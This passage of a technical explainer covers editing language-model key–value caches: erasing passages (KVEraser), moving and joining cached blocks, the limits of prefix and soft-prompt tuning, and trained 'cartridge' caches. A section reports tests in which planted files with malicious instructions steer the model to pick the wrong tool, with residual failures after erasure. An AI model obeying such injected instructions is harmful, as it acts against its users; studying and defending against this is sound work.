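| Qwen3-4B | the past | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the present | 66.3% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
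| Llama-3.2-3B | the past | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | the present | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | the past | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Rebuilding the entries improved answers about the present but badly damaged answers about the past. Shifting them made little difference to either. The later entries must therefore have preserved links from the hidden record. Whether those links are useful depends on the purpose of the edit, since someone who wants to erase the record would consider them a failure.

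### Deleting entries doesn't erase their influence

Cai and Cai tested how much information survives when its cache entries are deleted. In one of their examples, an early event sets register S to "online" and a later one says that register M mirrors S. They removed the early event's entries, kept the later event's and asked for the value of M, which no remaining text gave. Across 256 pairs of histories that differed only in the removed value, Qwen3-8B's answer changed with that value in 131 pairs. It followed the removed value in 130 of them and went the opposite way in none.

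Accuracy depended on the wording of the later event. Qwen3-8B gave the right value 83% of the time when one register "follows" another, but only 52%, about chance, when an alert flag "was written from" a check result. In both cases, a probe could read the value almost perfectly from the later event's entries. The model recovered simple states with two possible values well, but never a three-digit number. The model can therefore answer wrongly after deletion while the content is still in the cache, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the deleted text was unnecessary.

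### Erasing with learned entries

Someone may discover only after prefill that a passage is false or contains malicious instructions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, train a model to cancel the influence of such a passage without recomputing the text after it. The method, also called KVEraser, works as follows:

1. Keep the cache entries before the passage, which can't depend on it.
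2. Run the same model with a small LoRA adapter over the passage. The adapter has about 0.6% as many parameters as the model.
3. Replace the passage's entries with the keys and values this run produces, one for each original token.
4. Leave all the later entries unchanged, turn off the adapter and answer questions as usual.

The replacement entries have to make up for what the later entries still carry. For a single attention head, the researchers describe the desired effect roughly as

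contribution of the replacement entries ≈ what the later entries should contribute − what they do contribute

This is only an intuition, because softmax normalises all the weights together. Training doesn't enforce the equation. The unmodified model first answers a question about the text without the passage, and training then adjusts the adapter to make that same answer likely with the edited cache:

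loss = −Σ log p(next answer token | edited cache, question, answer so far)

Training has two stages. The first uses 80,000 examples. In each, the researchers inserted a 100-token passage into a long Wikipedia document on a similar subject, and the model has to produce the text next to a given phrase. Sometimes the phrase borders the inserted passage, so the model has to skip the passage. In other examples the phrase is elsewhere, which discourages the adapter from simply damaging the cache. The second stage uses about 11,500 examples of three tasks: removing one of two planted numbers, removing a misleading passage that precedes a factual question, and removing a file with instructions to pick the wrong tool.

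Li and colleagues tested the method on texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each text contained two numbers with the same label. They erased the earlier number, and the model then had to give only the later one. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show accuracy on sets of factual questions that weren't used in training.

| Method | Numbers, 1,000 tokens | Numbers, 32,000 tokens | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
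|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute all later entries | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KVEraser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Recompute the next 15% of the later text | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Delete the entries and close the gap | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Full recomputation scores 1.00 on the factual questions because the researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly without the misleading passage. On Qwen3-8B, KVEraser's total time rose by 29.6% between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while the time for full recomputation grew to 17.6 times its starting value.

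Closing the gap scored near zero on the number task, which is surprising because it did almost no harm in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3-8B's usual mistake was to give the correct number along with irrelevant ones, but not the erased number. The prompt allowed for several numbers, and the later entries may still have recorded that there were two. That might explain why the model didn't stop at one, but it hasn't been tested.

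### Functional erasure and exact removal

KVEraser is designed to make the model behave as if the passage had never appeared. This is functional erasure, and information from the passage can remain in the cache. The model computed all the later entries with the passage present, and KVEraser leaves them unchanged. The replacement entries also come from a run that includes the passage.

Some of the erased passage's influence survives KVEraser. On 822 factual questions with Qwen3-8B, it gave 94 wrong answers, about half of which relied on the erased passage. On 100 tool-selection tasks, it failed 14 times, each time choosing the tool specified in the malicious file. These failure rates are much lower than those of the other shortcuts, but they still leave a security risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

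The tests also measure answers to the kinds of question the adapter learned to handle. They don't include attempts to extract the passage from the cache, like the one in which Luo and colleagues rebuilt chat conversations from cached keys and values. Checking that private information is gone would require such an attempt. *Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) describes a cache-editing system with two modes for removing a passage. One removes the passage's entries but keeps the later ones, including any influence the passage had on them. The other recomputes everything after the passage, and is meant for cases such as removing sensitive content or meeting a legal duty to delete it.

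### Moving a block of text

A system may want to process a document once and reuse its cache in many prompts, at different positions. Rotary position encoding makes the change of position easy. Write R(p) for the rotation at position p. Rotations add up, so

R(a) · R(b) = R(a + b)

To move a cached key by Δ positions, it is enough to rotate it again:

new key = R(Δ) · old key

Suppose one pair of numbers in a key rotates by 10° per position. At position 3, the pair has rotated by 30°. Moving the key to position 12 requires another 90°, for a total of 120°, the same as if the model had computed the key there. Values aren't rotated, so they stay as they are. In one of Li's tests, a moved block led to the same decision as full recomputation 78% of the time with the extra rotation, but only 18% without it.

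Rotation corrects the block's position, but the model had computed the block without the text that now precedes it. The resulting error is largest in the first few tokens. In the full prompt, the block's first token would have attended to earlier text, but in isolation it could attend only to itself, which is the condition that produces an attention sink. *DARIC* (2026) reports that recomputing the first tokens of each block effectively reduces the error, and that the total error grows with the number of blocks. For a block of user facts on Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing a single token raised the cosine similarity between the next-token scores and those of full recomputation from 0.94 to 0.994, where 1 means the same direction.

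### How closely does a moved block match?

Li moved blocks of instructions into new prompts on twelve models, and the similarity ranged from 0.90 to 0.999. Even when similarity is high, a small change in scores may change which option ranks first. On Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity was 0.997, but the decision stayed the same in only 93% of cases. Written reasoning changed more often, with the same chain appearing in 31–78% of cases.

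Li also tested complete tasks, which are more informative, by moving blocks that held conversations of about 20,000 tokens and asking each model 1,540 questions. Accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of full recomputation on three Qwen3 models and 2.7 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B. Moving a block also cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 3 for instructions of 2,000 tokens and 13.9 for instructions of 32,000.

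Cached blocks are harder to combine when one depends on another. In one test, a line named the setting that governed a request, and the setting's value appeared elsewhere. When both were in the same block, Llama-3.1-8B made the same decision as after full recomputation in 76% of 80 cases. When they were in different blocks, agreement fell to 46%, about the rate expected from guessing between two equally common decisions. The model had processed the blocks separately, so the second block's entries could not reflect the first line. Splitting two independent facts caused a drop of only 4 points, although Li measured that on a different model, Mistral-7B.

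Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, joined two caches on 200 HotpotQA questions that require linking facts from two passages. Qwen3-8B scored 84.0% when it read everything in one pass, and 78.0% when the two caches were joined with both numbered from position 0. With correct positions, it scored 84.5%, one more correct answer than in the single pass.

The version that scored 84.5% both corrected the positions and restored attention between the passages, so the whole recovery shouldn't be credited to the positions. The model processed the second passage with the first one's cache available, which is in principle the same computation as a single pass. *CacheWeave* (2026) reports that correcting positions alone still leaves a substantial loss on tasks that require reasoning across blocks.

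### Which tokens should be recomputed?

Recomputing a small share of the tokens with all the blocks in view can restore much of that missing attention. Teng and colleagues choose the tokens that the question attends to most:

score of token j = sum of the attention weights from all question tokens to j

They recompute the 15% of tokens with the highest scores. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the 15% on Qwen3-14B, with each document cached separately.

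| Method | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full pass | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Join the caches, recompute nothing | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Recompute the first tokens of each document | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Recompute the most changed entries (CacheBlend) | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Recompute the tokens the question attends to most | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The scores used to choose which tokens to recompute have to reflect the positions the tokens will have in the final prompt. When Teng and colleagues numbered every document from zero while choosing tokens, the result on 2WikiMQA fell from 0.50 to 0.45. The method also needs the question before it can choose tokens, so the system has to choose and recompute them again for each new question.

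Using attention to choose which tokens to recompute recovered only about 0.02 of the change on Qwen and Mistral in Mao and colleagues' test. They attribute the difference from joined documents to the kind of error in the cache. When documents are joined, each entry correctly represents its own document and lacks only information from the others, so a token is recomputed from sound entries. After an edit, the surrounding entries still carry the old fact, so a token recomputed from them carries it too.

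### Where should changing information go?

An assistant's record of facts about its user is reusable but likely to change. If the record comes before the conversation, changing it makes all the later cache entries outdated. Placing it at the end, just before the question, lets the system move or edit it with little computation, but the model then cannot use it while processing the conversation and has less chance to store conclusions in advance.

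Li compared accuracy with the record at the start and at the end of the prompt, using Qwen3-4B with a chain of thought and 192 simulated users per condition. Placing the record at the end made little difference when the record was 2,000 tokens long, but lowered accuracy by 0.09 at 16,000 tokens and 0.16 at 32,000. Both versions used full recomputation, so errors from moving the record can't explain the drop. Fewer stored conclusions would explain it, but Li did not patch the cache to check, and changing the order of a prompt can affect a model in other ways. Li still prefers late placement in most cases because it cut the total wait for first tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.3, but recommends early placement when the record is very long and accuracy is critical.

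## What can a learned prefix do?

Training can set the numbers in a cache entry directly, without computing them from text. KVEraser, by contrast, makes artificial entries by running an adapter over a passage. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adapts a model to a task by training a few keys and values that are placed before the text at every layer, while all of the model's weights stay frozen. These entries form a learned prefix, which stays the same for every input.

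### Training a prefix

Li and Liang trained prefixes for two tasks, turning tables of data into sentences with GPT-2 and summarising news articles with a model called BART. The frozen model reads the prefix, the input and the correct output, and training adjusts only the prefix to lower the usual loss:

loss = −Σ log p(next output token | prefix, input, output so far)

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each key and each value has 1,024 numbers, so one prefix position takes 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. The prefix for describing restaurants had about 250,000 numbers, or roughly five positions, compared with the model's 345 million weights.

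Adjusting these numbers directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang instead trained a smaller matrix, with one row per prefix position, and a feed-forward network that expands each row into keys and values for all layers. This is called reparameterisation. After training, they kept the resulting keys and values and discarded the matrix and the network.

The table compares the prefix with fine-tuning all the weights. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with reference texts, and higher is better.

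| Test | Full fine-tuning | Learned prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions (BLEU) | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Encyclopedia facts, familiar topics (BLEU) | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| Encyclopedia facts, new topics (BLEU) | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 37.25 | 36.05 |

The large advantage of prefixes on new topics shrank on GPT-2 Large, where they scored 47.7 and fine-tuning scored 43.1. Prefixes also beat fine-tuning when training data was scarce, by an average of 2.9 BLEU with 50 to 500 examples.

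Longer prefixes improved results up to about 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling but test scores dropped slightly, a sign of overfitting. The prefix's initial values mattered most when there was little training data. Random values gave poor and variable results, while the model's activations for real words worked much better. Even irrelevant words such as "elephant" helped, though "summarization" was slightly better for summaries.

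Placing the trained entries between the input and the output, instead of before the input, lowered the restaurant score from 69.7 to at most 67.9. Li and Liang's explanation follows from the causal mask: entries after the input can influence only the output, while entries before it can also influence how the model processes the input.

### Hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant described a simpler method, the soft prompt, in 2021. It trains vectors only at the input layer, where they take the place of token embeddings. The frozen model then computes the keys and values at every layer from these vectors, as it would for real tokens. Li and Liang also tested this version, which scored 62.2 on the restaurant task with 10 vectors and 61.9 with 20, well below the full prefix.

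An ordinary prompt made of tokens is called a hard prompt in this context. The three methods can be ordered by what they can express:

hard prompt < soft prompt < learned prefix

Each method can do everything the one before it can. The embeddings of a hard prompt are one possible soft prompt, and the cache entries computed from a soft prompt are one possible prefix. The reverse doesn't hold, because most vectors aren't the embedding of any token, and most sets of keys and values aren't what the model would compute from any input vector.

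Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, tested whether a model can use the extra freedom of a soft prompt. When they gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, it produced 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single input vector instead, they found 46,812 in a search that wasn't exhaustive. They also constructed a transformer in which one vector can specify any mapping from input tokens to output tokens. The vector works as a lookup table that the network's weights are designed to read. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that works this way.

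### The limit within one layer

The identity for groups of entries shows what a prefix does to one attention head:

output = (1 − λ) · o(text) + λ · o(prefix)

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. In the earlier example, the head attended to "the red door" with weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If we add a prefix entry with a score of 2 and a value of (0, 0, 0, 10), the prefix takes 0.40 of the attention, and the weights of the three words fall to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.15. The output changes from (0.09, 6.65, 0.98, 0) to (0.05, 3.99, 0.59, 3.99). The prefix adds to the last component and shrinks the others, but "red" still gets 2.7 times as much attention as "door". No prefix can change that ratio in this layer if the query and the text's keys stay the same.

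The addition can vary from token to token, because the query affects how much attention the prefix receives and, if there are several prefix entries, how their values are mixed. In the prefixes Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the division of attention among the prefix positions hardly varied with the input. They suggest that each trained vector has to both attract attention and supply useful content, which may prevent longer prefixes from using all their capacity.

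### Can a prefix teach a new skill?

Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes can elicit or combine skills a model already has but can't teach it a completely new one. They trained small transformers on lists of digits, froze them and trained prefixes for various tasks. The four tasks in the table are sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each number and adding 2 to each number.

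| Pretraining | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort upwards (1 layer) | Sort downwards | 0% |
| Four tasks (1 layer) | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| Four tasks (40 layers) | Sort upwards, then add 1 | 93% |
| Four tasks (40 layers) | Count how often each number occurs | 1% |

In the first row, the model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Sorting in descending order requires attending to the largest first, and a prefix can't reverse the learned order. Full fine-tuning could, and reached 85%. In the second row, the input didn't indicate which task to do, so without a prefix the model got each task right about a quarter of the time. Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel, and the prefix pushes the feed-forward network towards one of the answers.

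The counting result matters more, because the limit within one layer doesn't fully determine what a prefix can do in a deep model. On a four-layer model, LoRA with as many trained numbers as a 12-position prefix learned to count with 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%. The number of parameters therefore can't explain the prefix's failure. But these models had been trained on only four narrow tasks. A large language model has far more skills to combine, so which tasks would be new to it is much harder to determine.

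### Two examples that no prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stricter result for single-layer transformers. Under mild conditions on the weights, it is possible to construct two training examples such that no soft prompt of any length fits both.

The two inputs end with the same token but begin with different ones. With only one layer, the last token's query is the same in both, so the prompt contributes the same vector p each time, although its share λ can differ. Suppose attention to the text alone gives (0, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second, and the correct answers require (1, 0) and (0, 2). Then p has to satisfy two equations:

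(1 − λ₁) · (0, 0) + λ₁p = (1, 0), so p = (1/λ₁, 0)

(1 − λ₂) · (0, 1) + λ₂p = (0, 2), so p = (0, (1 + λ₂)/λ₂)

The first equation places p on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, away from the origin, so no vector satisfies both. A longer prompt only adds more ways to choose p. In experiments on three such pairs, adding prompt vectors stopped reducing the error after a certain length, while LoRA on the feed-forward network reduced it almost to zero.

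The proof as it stands doesn't extend to deep models. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove a limit for deep models only under restrictive conditions, including a bound on the size of the prompt's vectors. When they trained soft prompts on LLaMA-7B, the size of the vectors kept growing until the loss levelled off, so ordinary training may not keep them within such a bound.

The same paper also constructs a transformer that can be prompted to approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Petrov and colleagues later reported a positive result of their own in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). These results are compatible with the failures above because what a prefix can do depends on the model's weights.

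### What changes in deeper models?

In a model with many layers, a prefix in the first layer changes the queries and keys of later layers, so the relative weights among the text tokens can change there, as Petrov and colleagues acknowledge. In a simplified model without feed-forward networks, they find that the first layer's prefix adds terms to a second-layer attention score that depend on the query's token or the key's token, but no new term that depends on both. For example, the prefix could raise the scores between later tokens and "red" in general, but it couldn't introduce a new rule for which tokens match, as fine-tuning can. Feed-forward networks between the layers allow more complicated effects, and there is no comparable proof for models that include them.

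In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed attention patterns can't explain why prefixes do badly on current models. Their examples, just one from each of two datasets, show that a prefix visibly changes attention among the text tokens in the final layer. They also compared internal vectors at layer 18 of tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B with those of the unmodified model, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical vectors. The score was 0.82 with a 32-position prefix and 0.998 with LoRA. This is indirect evidence about attention, because the score compares vectors rather than attention weights. But it fits what the architecture implies, and it shows that the prefix isn't too weak to affect the model's vectors.

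They attribute the problem to a trade-off instead. The prefix and the text share the same attention, so if one is much longer than the other, it can take most of that attention. Training could give the prefix higher-scoring keys to compensate for long texts, but the prefix might then take too much attention from short ones.

To test their account, they trained models on one example per category with several methods, three of which appear in the table.

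| Task and model | Learned prefix | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, Llama-2-7B | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Topics, Llama-2-7B | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Dates, Llama-2-7B | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Emotions, Qwen2.5-3B | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| Topics, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Dates, Qwen2.5-3B | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |

PrefixMemory-Tuning removes the competition for attention. It leaves the ordinary attention output at full strength and adds φ(q) · M, where φ is a simple function of the query and M is a trained matrix:

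output = o(text) + φ(q) · M

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that dilution was the problem. The method also replaces the prefix's keys and values with a more flexible matrix, and either change could explain the gain. The inputs were mostly short, such as single online comments, so dilution by long text probably didn't cause the poor scores. A direct test would train one prefix and measure its effect on texts of increasing length.

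### Prefixes trained for reasoning

In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) report much better results from ordinary prefix tuning. They trained prefixes for Llama-2 on about 400,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning examples of up to 4,096 tokens. They compared the prefixes with LoRA, full fine-tuning, soft prompts and worked examples in the prompt.

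On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prefix beat the best result from putting examples in the prompt by 44.8 percentage points. It used 90% less computation when answering, because the model did not have to process the examples. To reach 50% accuracy, the prefix needed 59% less training data than LoRA, or 46% fewer trained parameters. It also beat LoRA on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

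On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, the prefix scored 41.92%, the highest of any method. Gupta and colleagues report that this is 11% higher than the score from full fine-tuning. If that is a relative difference, it comes to about eight questions, which could easily be chance. With the prefix, the model also wrote 34% less than it did after full fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the prefix stores procedures that a fine-tuned model has to write out, but they didn't test this.

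The prefix did not improve accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Accuracy stayed at about 13%, while training the weights lowered it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to having excluded longer reasoning examples from the training data.

These results seem hard to reconcile with the six tests where the prefix lost to LoRA, but the studies differ in ways that could matter. Gupta and colleagues had far more training data, and they found that both reparameterisation and starting from real text improved accuracy on the mathematics tasks, as Li and Liang had found on theirs. The prefix that Gupta and colleagues trained also worked alongside thousands of tokens of reasoning, so dilution isn't inevitable when training includes long texts.

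Gupta and colleagues also prove that a prefix can sometimes express more than LoRA. They count how many independent new directions each method can add to the values in one layer:

LoRA: at most the smaller of its rank and the number of independent directions in the text's vectors

prefix: at most the number of prefix positions

If all the text's vectors lie on one line, changing the value matrix with LoRA still gives values on one line, while two prefix entries can point in any two directions. Long and varied texts have vectors in many directions, so in practice LoRA's rank usually limits how many directions it can add. A 256-position prefix can then add more directions than rank-64 LoRA.

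This proof is consistent with the argument that prefixes can't teach new skills. It concerns which values are available to a head, while Petrov and colleagues' limit concerns how tokens attend to one another. The LoRA that learned to count changed only the feed-forward networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

It is unclear whether the prefix taught Qwen or Llama to reason. Both models had already been trained on a great deal of text, and the prefix may have helped them select and combine methods learned in that training. Benchmark scores are not enough to tell which happened. A better test would use a procedure that is certain to be absent from the original training data.

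### Predicting coins

With a simpler task, it is possible to calculate exactly what a prompt should achieve. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The best prediction for the next flip is then

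probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

A network trained on many such sequences learns to approximate this formula. Its weights stay fixed, but it adapts to each coin as it reads. In this account, a prompt is evidence about which task the model has been given.

Suppose the target is always a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads. A hard prompt of six flips with one head gives a first prediction of 2/8 = 0.25, and six tails give 1/8 = 0.125. In either case the network keeps revising its estimate with each new flip, although the estimate should stay at 0.2. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads would give 21/102 = 0.206 and make later revisions small. Trained soft prompts did better than any hard prompt of the same length. With six vectors, they reached optimal performance over the 50 flips used in training and lost little accuracy up to 200 flips.

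A mixture of two coins was harder. Half of the sequences came from a coin with probability 0.2 and half from one with 0.8, so the best predictor should start undecided and then quickly settle on one of them. After h heads and t tails, however, the plausibility of a probability p is proportional to

pʰ · (1 − p)ᵗ

This curve can't have two separate peaks, so no sequence of flips can make the network predict as if the coin's bias were either 0.2 or 0.8, with nothing in between. Soft prompts improved on the untuned network but never became optimal, even with 25 vectors, whereas full fine-tuning and LoRA did. The network could already predict each coin separately, so a prompt can't always correctly combine abilities that a network already has.

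The theory strictly applies only to hard prompts, and soft prompts can depart far from it. When Genewein and colleagues attached soft prompts to a transformer with random, untrained weights, it came close to optimal performance on both the mixture and the random coins, though its accuracy fell quickly beyond 50 flips. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that on language tasks, a learned prefix on an untrained GPT-2 barely beat always choosing the most common answer. A plausible reason is that predicting coins requires little more than averaging the flips, which attention can do without training, whereas language tasks need knowledge that only training provides.

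### Can learned entries be read as words?

One way to interpret a soft prompt is to find the token whose embedding is closest to each trained vector. The result looks like text, but training does not require the vectors to stay close to any token. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues found that the vectors grew larger during training in their LLaMA-7B experiment, and they note that soft prompts typically end up larger than the embeddings of real text, so even the nearest token can be far away.

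The coin experiment shows that such a translation can lower performance even with the best possible choice of tokens. Genewein and colleagues tried all 2⁶ = 64 hard prompts of six flips, and none performed as well as the trained soft prompt. With a large vocabulary, some hard prompt might come closer to the soft prompt's performance, but it wouldn't necessarily be the one made of the nearest tokens.

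A learned prefix is harder still to translate, because its keys and values in deeper layers may not correspond to any input. Gupta and colleagues compared the prefix's values in Llama-2's last layer with the directions that account for 90% of the variation in the model's ordinary values. They report that 70–90% of the prefix's size lies outside those directions. By their formula, a random vector would typically score above 70% too, because in most heads the ordinary values occupy less than half of the available dimensions. The measurement therefore shows that training didn't confine the prefix to the usual directions, but not that training favored new ones.

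Starting from the activations of real words doesn't make the final prefix readable either, since training can move every number away from its starting point. Studying what a prefix makes the model do may be more informative. Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes to test for skills, reasoning that if training a prefix fails, the model probably lacks something the task requires. The coin mixture is a reason not to rely on this test too heavily, because the prompt failed there even though the network could predict both coins.

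## Can a small trained cache replace a document?

Researchers can also train a prefix to stand in for one particular text. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cartridges* for texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, and they call the trained cache a cartridge. The method suits texts that people ask about repeatedly, such as a patient's records, because one round of training serves every later question.

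### How self-study works

The training procedure, called self-study, has six steps:

1. Choose the number of entries, p, and start with the keys and values the model computes for the first p tokens of the text.
2. Pick a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the text.
3. Give the model the chunk and a general instruction, such as to ask for a summary, and let it write a question.
4. Let a second copy of the model, with the same chunk in its prompt, write the answer.
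5. Run the model over this conversation twice, once with the chunk in the prompt (the teacher) and once with only the trained cache (the student).
6. Adjust the keys and values to bring the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over the tokens of the conversation:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ P(w) · ln[P(w) / Q(w)]

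Here P(w) and Q(w) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the teacher gives "aspirin" 0.8 and "ibuprofen" 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 = 0.19.

A simpler method is to train the cache to predict the document's own text. On a company's annual report, the resulting cache reproduced the report almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but did badly on other kinds of question. Training had rewarded only continuing the report, so the cache entries had not been trained to respond to the different query vectors that a question about it produces.

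Both the conversations and the loss contribute to the improvement. When Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the conversations but trained the cache only to predict the next token, it scored 24.9 on a translation test, compared with 33.5 when they trained it to match the teacher's probabilities. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one raised the score on the same test from 24.1 to 32.0.

In that test, Llama-8B translates from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. The model can process only 128,000 tokens at once, but self-study needs only one chunk of the book at a time. The model did as well with the resulting cache as with a hand-shortened version of the book. A drawback of working in chunks is that no training conversation directly rewards linking facts from distant parts of a text.

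### How far can the cache shrink?

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained small caches that matched the performance of the full text with 38.6 times less memory, on average across their benchmarks. The reduction was about 10-fold for patient records and 100-fold for research papers. Training a cache for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors.

In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cache per document for Qwen3-8B, and a larger model wrote the questions. The table shows scores when the model had only the relevant document's cache.

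| Documents | No text | Full text | 2× smaller | 10× smaller | 100× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Financial reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.7 | 23.0 |

Tables of numbers lose the most, probably because a model can't infer a missing number from context. Hardalov and colleagues suggest that the stories lose little partly because many of them were in the model's original training data.

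An independent test gave weaker results. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, followed the published method on patient records with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 41.5% with no record, 48.7% with the untrained starting entries and 59.2% after training. Training corrected 195 of 1,000 answers but made 90 correct ones wrong. No cache size met the accuracy target and also achieved a tenfold reduction.

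### What do the trained keys and values hold?

In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) studied how cache entries change during training. The values often rotated about ten times as far as the keys, and caches trained on different texts ended up with very similar keys. Diaz then took a cache trained on patient records and replaced its keys with those of a cache trained on another text, keeping the values. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 200 five-option questions, for which guessing would give about 40.

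| Model | Source of the new keys | Own keys | Swapped keys | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Financial report | 76 | 68 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Financial report | 60 | 57 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | Research paper | 71 | 57 | 40 |

Diaz concludes that the keys are stable routers that different documents can share, while the values hold most of the compressed content. The swap had a larger effect than the totals suggest. Llama-3.1-8B went from 76 correct answers to 68, but it lost 42 of the original 76 and gained 34 new ones. It kept the other 34, not far above the roughly 26 expected if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated.

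The swap is also limited as evidence because both caches started from the same Wikipedia article about gradients and their keys hardly changed during training, so it replaced keys with near copies. Since that article contains nothing about the patients, the result suggests that training put most of the patient-specific content into the values. But it doesn't show that keys hold no content. Those keys may still hold information about gradients, and in ordinary caches Luo and colleagues rebuilt text from keys, while Qin and colleagues found names in them. The caches also had four to six times less training than the best published ones, and better caches might depend more on their keys. Swapping in keys from a cache that started from a different text would be a harder test.

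Generic keys could be enough because of how attention weights the values. If the keys are fixed, each query always produces the same attention weights. Suppose a question about Ann gives two cache entries weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a question about Bob gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Training can then find values that produce any desired output for each question. But if both questions give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the outputs are identical whatever the values are. The keys therefore don't need to contain the answers, but they limit which questions can produce different outputs from the head.

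Zweiger and colleagues use this directly by keeping some of a document's own keys and calculating new values by least squares, so that the head's outputs match those of the full cache as closely as possible. On long stories with a cache 50 times smaller, their method scored higher than a cartridge and took about a hundredth of the time, though more training might have improved the cartridge. The keys came from the document, and choosing which ones to keep also uses information about it.

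The choice of keys can matter a lot for exact lookup. In *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) compressed lists of random names and ten-digit phone numbers to a sixteenth of their size. They chose about a fifth of the starting entries so that the keys lay far apart, then trained the whole cache. Qwen3-1.7B found the right number 80.7% of the time. When they started with random entries from the same list in place of that fifth, accuracy fell to 20.5%, even though training could still change those entries' keys and values. Keys are evidently not interchangeable when a model has to distinguish many similar names, which was probably needed less often for the patient questions in the swap experiment.

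The starting entries also matter for ordinary questions. On patient records, Eyuboglu and colleagues reached 29.9% accuracy when training started from random vectors, 51.3% from the entries of random tokens and 55.3% from the entries of the document's opening. Most of the improvement came from starting with entries the model could have computed from tokens, regardless of which tokens. This fits the idea that keys share generic features that let queries match them, although the three versions differed in their values as well as their keys.

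### Answers to unrelated questions

Users may ask about things unrelated to the cached document, such as Saturn when a medical record is loaded. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models on such unrelated questions and instructions. Cartridges, the trained caches, lowered accuracy on general knowledge and made the models worse at following instructions. The models also more often invented quotations from the document or credited it with the answer. Cartridges interfered more than the full document in the prompt did. Caches made by eviction interfered less but preserved less of the document.

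Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 54.7% with a small cartridge to 54.3% with a large one. This comparison would not show any loss that both cartridges caused.

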